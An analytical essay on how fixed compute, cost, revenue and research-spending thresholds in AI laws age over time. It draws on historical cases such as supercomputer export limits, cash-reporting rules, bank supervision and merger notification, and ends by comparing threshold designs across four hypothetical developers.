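Outside evaluation could cost much more than paperwork. Anthropic's draft would require an assessment every 180 days, and some tests of dangerous abilities need human participants. The draft would let companies hire evaluators that certify their own qualifications. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, worries that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. That would make compliance easier for a growing company but make the audits less useful.

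Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, two legal researchers, argue that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply, which would narrow the advantage of companies with large legal departments. They suggest that some rules could take effect only once AI can handle most of the compliance work. AI will probably be able to draft transparency reports, collect records and run standard tests. A startup would still need people to run experiments with human participants, deal with an independent auditor and take legal responsibility for the answers. If compliance costs fall about as fast as the price of computing, the 8 to 21 percent in the table would stay closer to today's 1.6 to 4.2 percent.

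### Would the rules help the largest companies?

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence for Sacks's worry that regulation favors incumbents. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Most of the effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

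The GDPR comparison fits a threshold with no size test better than it fits Anthropic's proposal. The GDPR applies to companies of every size, as do the AI Act's duties above 10^25 operations. A rule that puts its main costs only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue gives smaller competitors a slight advantage until they reach that size. A startup might limit its growth to stay below the line, though the compliance costs estimated so far seem too small to justify giving up much revenue.

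So far, the price of computing has been a much bigger obstacle for new developers than regulation. Computing power was already becoming more concentrated before any of the American state laws took effect. A company that can't raise $100 million for a training run of 10^26 operations can't compete at that scale, and saving a few hundred thousand dollars on compliance would not change that. At 10^25 operations, regulation could become a larger obstacle relative to computing costs as training runs get cheaper.

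The AI Act is therefore the closest test of Sacks's prediction. But the Commission has been able to enforce it only since August, so it is too early to know whether the rules will drive small developers out or lead them to train smaller models. Z.ai trained its newer models with fewer than 10^25 operations, but better training methods and a shortage of chips could explain that as easily as the law.

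Some safety advocates complain instead that Anthropic's draft is too weak. Hashim objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and that Congress would have to pass another law to make the rules stricter. These limits would protect startups from one kind of scope creep, since officials could not gradually add such standards to their duties. But a future Congress could lower or remove the revenue test, and companies already in the lower tier would then face the full duties without training anything new.

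## What happened to fixed thresholds in other fields of law?

No one will know for years how the AI thresholds have aged, but American regulators have long experience with fixed numbers in other fields. The closest parallel is a limit on the speed of exported computers. Three others are dollar thresholds for reporting cash transactions, supervising large banks and reviewing mergers. Four hand-picked cases can't show how often thresholds creep, but they show how it can happen, who corrects it and how long that takes.

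### Desktop computers become supercomputers

Fast computers can help a country design nuclear weapons or break codes, so the United States has long required a license to export them to many destinations. In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one that exceeded 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, roughly 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold.

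The executive branch could change the limit by regulation, and often did. It raised the definition to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, then in 1996 sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 needed no license, while Tier 4 countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. For civilian buyers there, the license threshold rose 27-fold in six years:

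| Announced | License needed above (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The gap of more than three years after 1996 had a political cause. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* describes how Congress tightened the rules in response to reports that American computers had turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military research institute. A November 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold only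 after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

In July 1999 President Clinton announced that the threshold would rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, but the change could not take effect before January 2000. By then, some desktop computers already exceeded the 2,000 threshold, which was written to define supercomputers. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, lists two single chips above that threshold that were on sale in October 1999, Motorola's G4 at 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's Athlon at 2,130.

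Dan Hoydysh, who represented a coalition of computer companies, told a Senate committee that Apple had been unable to sell its new G4 desktops in more than 50 countries until the change took effect. He said IBM had a similar problem with its Aptiva personal computers (*Statement of Dan Hoydysh*, 2000).

Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), an exporter could sell a high-performance computer to a civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country without a license if it gave notice and no department objected. Sales to military buyers required a license. The bureau estimated that the form took 45 minutes to complete by hand. That paperwork and a wait of up to ten days were a small burden on the sale of a supercomputer, but they could make it impractical to sell a desktop through ordinary shops. A small AI developer could face the same mismatch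 if duties designed for a $100 million training run applied to one that cost $2 million.

The problem lasted only a few months because the increase was already on its way when the new desktops went on sale. Congress also cut the wait for increases from six months to 60 days, in a change that became law in October 2000. The House had voted for the cut 415 to 8 and the Senate 86 to 11, as Computerworld (2000) reported that July. By October, the next increase already faced the same problem. In February the president had announced a notification threshold of 12,500 MTOPS, effective in August, but Hoydysh expected business computers with four of Intel's forthcoming Itanium chips to exceed 23,700.

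Most of the sales the rules covered seem to have been harmless. From November 1997 through August 1999, the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for Tier 3 countries. Only 141 of them, or 3.4 percent, required a license, which GAO treated as a sign of a possible connection to the military or to weapons proliferation. The rules also strained government staff. In January 2002, a Commerce official testified that inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, some of which were no longer fast enough to be worth controlling.

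### Did the increases go too far?

GAO repeatedly criticized the increases. In his 1999 report to Congress, the president conceded that computers between the old and new limits had important military uses, such as designing aircraft and developing antisubmarine sensors. The administration raised the limit because it thought these computers were too common to control, and it never assessed how their military use would affect American security. GAO found similar gaps in the justifications for both increases in 2000, and its *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS.

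Harold Johnson of GAO testified in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000) that the administration had also based its limits on the sales manufacturers expected, not on actual sales. The limits it announced in July 1999 roughly matched computers with four and eight Pentium chips that were due a year later. Using forecasts is a sensible way to keep a threshold from going out of date before it takes effect, but these forecasts came from companies that want a higher threshold.

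None of this proves that the increases did harm. Johnson thought a proper analysis might show that the serious dangers began above the existing limits, but nobody had done one. The Russian and Chinese cases don't show whether the increases did harm either, because both involved sales that evaded the license rules.

Meanwhile, the limit missed some of the computing power it was meant to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the Tier 3 limit was 28,000. A country that couldn't import a fast machine could buy many slower ones, although running a cluster took more skill and labor. The limit therefore covered too many desktops at about the same time as it missed clusters, and no single number could have fixed both problems.

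Replacing MTOPS took much longer than raising the threshold. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments had already called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favored ending the controls on high-performance computers, but the 1997 law prevented it, and the House narrowly rejected a partial repeal in 2003. The government replaced MTOPS in April 2006 with a formula measured in "weighted teraflops," after exporting countries had agreed on it (*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, Federal Register, 2006). Supporters of MTOPS had argued that an imperfect measure was better than none, as defenders of compute thresholds do today.

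### Fifty years at $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury, under rules that implement the Bank Secrecy Act. The reports are meant to help investigators find money laundering. The Treasury chose the figure in 1972, when it was more than a typical household earned in a year, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*

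In December 2024, GAO found that the Treasury had never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. Adjusted from 1972, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Inflation had gradually extended the rule from very large cash payments to ones about the price of a used car, although its wording had not changed.

Banks and others already filed about 9 million reports in 1992, and GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993) found that more than half were for $20,000 or less. The annual number has risen by about 62 percent since fiscal year 2002. GAO thought inflation might have contributed, but growth in the economy and in banking could also have played a part. Law enforcement used only a small share of the reports that GAO reviewed.

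According to a Treasury estimate cited in an earlier GAO study, doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have cut the number of reports by 65 percent in 2018. The doubled threshold is still less than a third of the inflation-adjusted figure.

The $10,000 threshold is set by regulation, so the Treasury could have raised it without Congress's permission, but it left the figure unchanged for half a century. One likely reason is that unread reports are little burden to the government, while an official who raised the threshold might be blamed if investigators later missed a criminal. The Treasury bureau that collects the reports agreed with GAO's 2024 recommendations, which included steps to reduce the number of reports that nobody uses.

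At the same rate of inflation, an unadjusted revenue floor of $500 million would be worth about $69 million in today's money after 51 years.

### The $50 billion bank

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, Congress wanted closer supervision of banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 automatically applied stricter rules to every bank with more than $50 billion in assets. These included stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Congress had written the number into the statute, so it had to pass another law to change it.

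It did so in May 2018, eight years later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, the change exempted the five American banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from nearly all of the stricter rules. The Federal Reserve could decide case by case whether to apply most of the rules to the 11 banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. The full set remained automatic only for banks above $250 billion.

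Scope creep explains little of this change. Consumer prices rose only about 15 percent between 2010 and 2018, so an inflation adjustment would have moved the threshold to roughly $58 billion. Congress raised the threshold fivefold because a majority had come to believe the original was too low. Supporters said the bill would provide needed relief and help the economy grow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)* (2018). Opponents said it would weaken important protections to benefit large banks.

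The old rule also had a problem that raising the threshold alone would not have solved. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* warns that a single cut-off can create a "cliff," where a bank just above the line faces far more regulation than one just below it. This gives banks near the line a reason to stay small. The 2018 law replaced the single cut-off with several steps, much as the FRONTIER Act would do for AI developers.

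Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, which put it in the group that Congress had freed from automatic coverage. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reviewed the failure and put part of the blame on the 2018 law and on how the Fed had carried it out, which he said had lowered standards and made supervision less assertive. He also blamed the bank's managers, and Fed supervisors who had been slow to make them fix known problems.

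Defenders of the 2018 law replied that the Fed could still apply stricter rules to a bank of that size. They also noted that rising interest rates had caused the bank's failure, while the Fed's main stress scenario in 2022 had assumed falling rates, so more stress testing might not have helped. Both points are fair, but they don't fully justify the law, because it removed rules that would otherwise have applied automatically. Of the four cases, this one provides the strongest evidence that a correction went too far.

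### A threshold that adjusts itself

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before they complete it. From 1976 the main threshold was a fixed $15 million. In 2000 Congress raised it to $50 million and told the commission to adjust it every year from 2005 in line with gross national product, the total income of the country's residents.

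The threshold has since risen to $126.4 million in 2025 and $133.9 million in 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026). The commission announced the latest increase, of 5.93 percent, on January 14, and it applied to deals closing on or after February 17. The increase didn't require the commission to decide whether it was wise or legislators to vote on it.

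The threshold has risen faster than prices because it is indexed to national income, which also grows with population and productivity. At today's prices, the $50 million of 2000 would be a little under $100 million. Some deals that would have required notice in 2000 therefore no longer do, even after allowing for inflation. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that the threshold tends to rise every year except in recessions, when it can fall and bring smaller deals back under the rule.

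In 1999 the Clinton White House wanted to tie export limits on computers to the power of chips that sold in the hundreds of thousands each month. The Defense Department refused to accept automatic indexing, since a chip can be both common and useful to a foreign army.

### Why AI thresholds go out of date faster

Giving officials the power to change a threshold didn't ensure that they would use it. The Commerce Department and the Treasury could both act by regulation, but Commerce changed its limits five times between 1994 and 2000, while the Treasury kept the same figure for half a century. Industry pressure can't fully explain the difference, because banks also asked for a higher threshold. Computer makers did have the advantage of being able to name particular products they couldn't sell. The European Commission has a similar power over the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and the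 two American examples support opposite predictions about whether it will keep the number up to date.

Where only Congress could act, it took eight years to raise the bank threshold and 24 years to raise the one for mergers. California, New York and Illinois have also put their AI thresholds in statutes, and a delay of that length would matter far more for computing than for dollar amounts. Prices rose about 7.3-fold from 1972 to 2023. The table compares how long other quantities would take to change by the same factor, at the rates that Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues estimate for AI:

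| Quantity | Yearly growth | Time to grow 7.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, 1972 to 2023 | 4% | 51 years |
| Tier 3 computer limit, 1996 to 2002 | 73% | 3.6 years |
| AI computing that a dollar buys | 49% | 5 years |
| Compute used to train frontier models | Fivefold | 15 months |
| Efficiency of AI training | Sixfold | 13 months |

For a small developer, the price of computing matters most. If that price keeps falling at the current rate, the cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold will fall about ten times as fast as inflation eroded the $10,000 figure, though somewhat more slowly than the government raised its limit on exported computers. If a legislature waited eight years, as Congress did with the banks, the same number of operations would cost about a twenty-fourth as much.

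More efficient training has no real equivalent in the other cases. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS was no faster in 1999 than in 1996, and $10,000 in cash bought less each year. But as training methods improve, 10^25 operations produce a more capable model each year. If officials raised an AI threshold whenever ordinary developers reached it, as the Commerce Department did with computers, they would exempt increasingly powerful models.

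*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) warned that a compute threshold can become too strict or too loose, and recommended reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

Even with a yearly review, an AI threshold would become much more outdated between adjustments than the merger threshold does. The merger threshold was about 6 percent out of date just before its 2026 adjustment. After a year, an AI threshold meant to follow the largest training runs could be five times too low, and one meant to follow a fixed level of capability could be six times too high. Anyone writing an indexing formula for AI would have to choose between those aims first.

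American officials would also have less information than the Commerce Department had in 1999. Chip makers told the government how fast their next products would be, and anyone could check the speed of a computer on sale. AI developers keep most of their compute totals secret.

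## How could a threshold be written to keep its intended scope?

Before lawmakers choose a number or a formula, they have to decide what the threshold should keep constant. It could cover models at a fixed level of danger, such as any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or it could cover whoever leads the field, because people understand the newest models least. In the first year, the two options cover nearly the same companies. After that, they cover different ones, because better training methods let smaller developers reach the fixed level of danger while the leaders move on to more capable models.

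A threshold that rises with the most advanced models covers few companies, but it stops covering developers whose models are as dangerous as the ones it used to cover. If the threshold is instead tied to a fixed level of danger, it keeps covering such models and eventually applies to startups and universities. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act takes the first approach, because it compares models with "the most advanced" ones without naming a date. SB 53 is harder to classify because its findings mention both catastrophic risk and sparing companies behind the frontier, while its fixed number tracks neither the level of danger nor the position of the frontier.

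### When should the number rise or fall?

Heim and Koessler would raise a threshold as regulators learn that the models above it are safe. Regulators covered large models in 2024 because those models might be dangerous, though no one had shown that they were, so better knowledge should let regulators stop covering some of them. Cheaper chips are a weaker reason to raise the threshold, because they don't make the models above it any safer.

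More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler think it should fall no faster than efficiency improves, and possibly more slowly. A capability becomes less dangerous if defenders use AI to repair software before attackers can exploit it, if fewer people want to do harm, or if hospitals and power companies are better prepared. The threshold could then stay where it is or even rise. They recommend a review at least every couple of months, and they think regulators should be able to override any formula that adjusts the threshold automatically.

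They also suggest a safety margin. When they wrote, improvements made after pre-training could add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A regulator that expected danger to begin at 10^26 operations might therefore set the threshold at 10^25, knowing that it would cover some harmless models.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a rule that would instead target models regulators don't yet understand. American chemicals law already works this way. Manufacturers need permission to make any substance not on a federal list of known substances. Under a similar AI law, a model would leave the frontier category once officials were familiar with its abilities and risks, so a startup that built an ordinary 2026-style model in 2029 would have few duties. But someone would have to decide when a model was familiar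 enough, and a familiar model can still be dangerous.

### Compute thresholds that adjust themselves

The simplest automatic design is a scheduled rise. The legislature writes a starting figure and a yearly increase into the statute, and no official has to act. If the threshold rose by 50 percent a year, about as fast as chips have been getting cheaper, it would be:

threshold after t years = 10^26 × 1.5^t

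The threshold would rise to 3.4 × 10^26 operations after three years and 5.8 × 10^27 after ten. Reaching it would always cost about $100 million, so small developers would stay below it.

The schedule depends on a guess about how fast computing prices will fall. Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly gain in computing per dollar in recent years range from about 6 percent to a doubling. If the threshold rose 50 percent a year, after three years it would be almost three times too high at the slower rate and less than half as high as it should be at the faster one. The legislature could instead tie the increase to an index of computing prices, much as Congress tied the merger threshold to national income, but the best figures available are a private research group's estimates.

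Even a perfect price forecast wouldn't keep dangerous models covered. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, then in three years a model just below the threshold would be as capable as one that takes about 7 × 10^28 operations to train with today's methods. No known developer has trained a model with close to that much compute.

A frontier-relative threshold rises with the compute used for the largest training run instead of on a fixed schedule. For example, a statute could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

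Regulators using this design must know how much compute the largest training run used, which its developer may keep secret. A company could also gain or lose duties because of a rival's decision. If one laboratory trained a model with ten times the compute of Grok 4, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and would no longer cover developers between the old and new figures, even though their models hadn't changed. If the leading developers stopped building larger models, as they seemed to after Grok 4, the threshold would stay the same while cheaper chips brought more companies over it.

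### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has already written one moving threshold into a regulation. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, published the AI Diffusion Rule on advanced chips and AI models. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Officials would normally approve exports to the United States' closest allies and refuse the rest, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

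The rule exempted open models, whose weights anyone can already download. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open one. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for closed models would rise to that figure. The government reasoned similarly when it raised its limits on exported computers in 1999, arguing that there is little point in controlling what buyers can easily get elsewhere.

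A separate test covered closed models built from open ones. They needed a license only if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. At Grok 4's cost per operation, 2.5 × 10^25 operations would cost about $25 million, so a startup that spent $100,000 adapting an open model would have been far below the limit. BIS (2025) applied the same one-quarter limit to the fine-tuning of controlled models at approved data centers abroad.

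The threshold could only go up, and any developer anywhere could raise it by publishing a large enough model. A Chinese company could have loosened an American security control this way. Whether a closed model was exempt also depended on how officials compared models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, describes the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, while ArentFox Schiff describes a comparison of training operations. The difference matters for an efficient developer, whose model may be more powerful than an open one trained with more compute.

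The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but GAO later found that the announcement wasn't a final action and that the rule remained on the books until the department completed a formal process. In mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the department was not enforcing the rule but had not formally withdrawn it. The floating threshold has therefore never been tested in practice. By public estimates, the main Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot models are all below 10^26, so none of them would have changed the threshold.

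### Floors based on training cost

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has pointed out that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers while computing is expensive. Adding a minimum training cost to the threshold is meant to preserve that exemption as prices fall. SB 1047 would have set the minimum at $100 million, with developers calculating the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

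Whether a threshold joins two tests with "or" or "and" matters as much as the numbers in them. In May 2024, SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version replaced the capability test with a cost floor, covering models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the capability test kept the bill from missing powerful models that took little compute, while the cost floor kept it from covering cheap models that took a lot.

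A cost floor works like a scheduled rise in the compute threshold, except that it follows actual prices. If a dollar buys 49 percent more computing each year, $100 million will pay for 3.3 × 10^26 operations in three years and 3.6 × 10^27 by 2035. A cost floor requires no forecast, but it also lets models become more capable each year without being covered.

A cost threshold also invites disputes about which costs to count. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, estimate that as much as 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. In their example, DeepSeek made a model by training Meta's Llama on about a million worked answers from its own larger model. They put the cost of that last stage at under $1,000 and the total, including all the related research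 at both companies, at close to $1 billion, so the same model could fall on either side of almost any cost threshold.

Similar choices affect the compute count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers can hide much of their work from the regulator if they may leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training. But the paper would let developers exclude freely available resources, which would help a startup that builds on an open model. A law that doesn't settle these questions leaves them to agencies and courts, whose strict reading could extend the law's coverage without any change to the threshold.

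### Revenue floors

Appenzeller and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a stake in how thresholds are written. They favor a revenue threshold because revenue shows that customers are using a product and that the company can pay for lawyers and auditors. Revenue is also much easier to measure than training cost, since a startup that adapts another company's model doesn't have to find out what that company spent on it.

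The law's scope then depends mostly on the size of the floor. Appenzeller and Perault cite a Colorado proposal with a $5 million cutoff, which they think would cover many startups, and a Texas proposal with a $100 billion cutoff. The Texas cutoff would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, two of the companies that frontier laws are mainly meant to cover.

Even a $500 million revenue floor can catch a young company. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* mentions one that reached that annual rate of revenue in about 15 months with few employees. A rule could require two consecutive years above that level, or phase in the duties, to give such a company time to hire compliance staff. However, the delay would apply even if the company's models were dangerous.

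The main objection to using revenue alone is that a rich laboratory can have little of it. Appenzeller himself says that a few doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million and train a model that some people would call frontier. At Grok 4's prices, $100 million buys 10^26 operations. A rule based only on revenue would not cover that group until it sold something, although its model could be stolen or escape its control before then. Revenue is therefore a good measure of who can afford to comply but a poor guide to who might cause harm.

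### Regulating the company

Research spending measures a developer's resources even before the developer has customers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Its sample text counts only spending on general models meant to match or surpass typical human reasoning, so a bank that spent more than $1 billion on fraud detection would not be covered.

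The duties would apply to all the company's activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Likewise, an AI developer could suddenly lose control of a safe model because an employee sabotaged its monitoring. A law that covers the company can address insider threats, stolen research secrets and models used only internally, regardless of how much compute any one model took to train.

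A threshold based on a company's research spending would solve the problem in Anthropic's December disclosure, since a laboratory with a huge research budget could not avoid regulation by training each model with slightly less than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than their models, so the legislature wouldn't have to revise the number as often. They estimate that five to ten companies are building frontier systems in the United States. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's policy paper both include research spending in their size tests.

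A company might try to avoid a spending test by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. But a spending test would miss small developers behind the frontier, and if many of them could build a model that helps with biological weapons, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest preparing society for attacks, partly by using frontier AI for defense. They also raise the possibility of restricting possession of powerful models, which would seriously limit personal liberty.

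### Capability definitions and presumptions

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace fixed numbers with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, would write the definition in consultation with the private sector and update it regularly. A single federal definition could also prevent the states' definitions from diverging.

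The proposal leaves open whether the standard would stay fixed or change as the best models improve. The think tank wants the standard to cover capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and also to keep the category relatively small. If many developers build models with the same dangerous capability, CAISI can't do both. Unless Congress specified which aim takes priority, CAISI would decide the law's scope each time it updated the definition.

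Developers would also find it hard to predict the result before training. One possible solution is "effective compute," which adjusts the amount of computation used in training to account for better methods. If today's methods were six times as efficient as last year's, 10^25 operations today would count as 6 × 10^25 of last year's. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, because researchers don't agree on how to measure the adjustment and outsiders would struggle to check it.

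A rebuttable presumption keeps a simple compute threshold and lets the regulator correct its mistakes afterward. Heim and Koessler approve of this part of the AI Act. A legislature could improve on the EU's procedure by letting every provider ask again for an exemption when its model becomes obsolete, and by exempting a model automatically if the regulator doesn't reply within, say, 60 days. But an overworked regulator might then exempt a dangerous model by missing the deadline. The presumption also doesn't cover models below the threshold, so the regulator would need the power to designate them individually, as the Commission can.

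### Four developers under each design

The designs are easier to compare with the same invented developers. The starting point is the end of 2026, and the second date is three years later:

- **A leading laboratory** trains its largest model with 5 × 10^26 operations now and 1.4 × 10^28 later. It has billions of dollars in both AI revenue and research spending.
- **An efficient laboratory** uses 9 × 10^25 operations at both dates, but its methods are twice as efficient as average. It spends $1.5 billion a year on research, and its AI revenue grows from $100 million to $800 million.
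- **A startup** fine-tunes an open model, adding 1 percent to its compute. The open model takes 10^25 operations now, and its successor takes 2.7 × 10^26. The startup's revenue grows from $20 million to $160 million.
- **A university group** spends $300,000 on each training run, which buys 3 × 10^23 operations now and 10^24 later. It sells nothing.

The largest training runs and the best open models grow threefold a year. This is slower than the fivefold average since 2020 because growth has recently paused. Training efficiency improves sixfold a year for everyone, and a dollar buys 49 percent more computing each year. The fixed capability level is that of an average model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026. Each cell gives the answer now, followed by the answer in three years.

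| Design | Leading laboratory | Efficient laboratory | Startup | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10^26 | Yes, yes | No, no | No, only if the open model's training counts | No, no |
| 10^26, rising 50% a year | Yes, yes | No, no | No, no | No, no |
| A tenth of the largest run | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, no | No, no |
| Diffusion Rule (exports of closed weights) | Yes, yes | No, no | No, no | No, no |
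| 10^26 and $100 million in training cost | Yes, yes | No, no | No, no | No, no |
| $500 million in AI revenue | Yes, yes | No, yes | No, no | No, no |
| $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | No, no | No, no |
| Fixed capability level | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| Rebuttable presumption at 10^25, with the EU's one-third test | Yes, yes | Yes, probably able to rebut | No, no | No, no |

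Every design covers the leading laboratory, so the choice among them depends on how they treat the other three. The scheduled rise and the cost floor both exempt the startup, even if a court counts the open model's original training toward the startup's total. After three years, that total would be about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, which is below the scheduled threshold of 3.4 × 10^26, and the computing would cost about $82 million, which is below the cost floor. But neither design ever covers the efficient laboratory, whose current model is only about four months behind the leader's.

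The frontier-relative threshold covers the efficient laboratory now but stops covering it later, when its new model will be far more capable than any model of 2026. The presumption could have the same effect, because after three years the laboratory would be about a year and a half behind the leader and could argue that its model no longer matched the most advanced ones.

The spending test covers both laboratories at both dates and exempts the startup and the university. If lawmakers want to regulate a few rich developers, it is the best of these designs. But it would exempt the university's 2029 model while covering the efficient laboratory's 2026 model, which is slightly less capable. Only the fixed capability level would cover both models.

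The university's 2029 model would fall below the fixed capability level if efficiency improved fourfold a year instead of sixfold. It might also fall short because some new methods help small training runs less than large ones. The startup's model would be above the level in either case, because it starts from someone else's large model.

The four examples also make the presumption look better than it is, because none of them is a small company that trains an ordinary model from scratch with slightly more than 10^25 operations. That company would have to rebut the presumption to be exempt.

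### Limits on lowering the threshold

Lawmakers can also control growth in coverage by limiting what officials may do. All such limits are a drawback if a real danger appears below the threshold. Suppose tests in 2029 show that models trained with 10^24 operations can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but the law applies only from 10^26. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for that ability would fall by about 14 percent with every month of delay.

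The FRONTIER Act lets an agency raise the threshold but not lower it. This gives small developers the firmest protection, since no agency could extend the law to them. It also makes a mistaken increase hard to undo, because only Congress could lower the threshold again. If Congress took a year to respond to the virus, developers would by then need only about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, which would cost around $50,000.

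A statute could let an agency lower the threshold temporarily, say for a year, after which the old number would return unless the legislature confirmed the change. The agency could respond quickly, and elected representatives would still have to vote on any lasting expansion. But if the legislature were deadlocked, the lower threshold would expire even if the danger remained. Developers might also put off expensive safety work in the hope that the rule would lapse.

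The legislature could require an agency to find, based on evidence, that models below the threshold pose a serious risk and that a narrower measure wouldn't work. GAO criticized the government for raising computer export limits without a proper analysis, which shows why such findings are useful. For AI, the agency would have difficulty gathering the evidence because developers below the threshold don't have to report to it. A separate power to test publicly available models would help.

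Federal procedure also adds delay. The usual process of public notice and comment takes several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, and White House review of major rules typically adds several more months. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause," as BIS did in October 2023 when it waived a 30-day wait for restrictions on chip exports to China. Congress could also write a shorter procedure into an AI law.

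American courts have recently made it harder for agencies to expand a vague definition. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that "small electric motors" included those of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, but a court accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. An official who wanted to lower an AI threshold would need clear authority from Congress. Without it, the official might hesitate to act in an emergency for fear of losing in court.

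**Legislative veto.** The EU lets Parliament or the Council block a new threshold before it takes effect, which adds a delay of three to six months. Congress can't copy this exactly, because the Supreme Court struck down single-chamber vetoes in 1983. Congress can overturn a federal rule by passing a resolution through both chambers, but the president can veto the resolution, so this is a weak check on an agency that shares the president's views. However, it causes little delay in an emergency if the rule takes effect before Congress votes.

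Officials can shrink a rule's coverage much faster than they can extend it. The Commerce Department, for example, stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule with an announcement, while a new control would have had to go through the formal process. Strict limits on lowering a threshold add to that imbalance.

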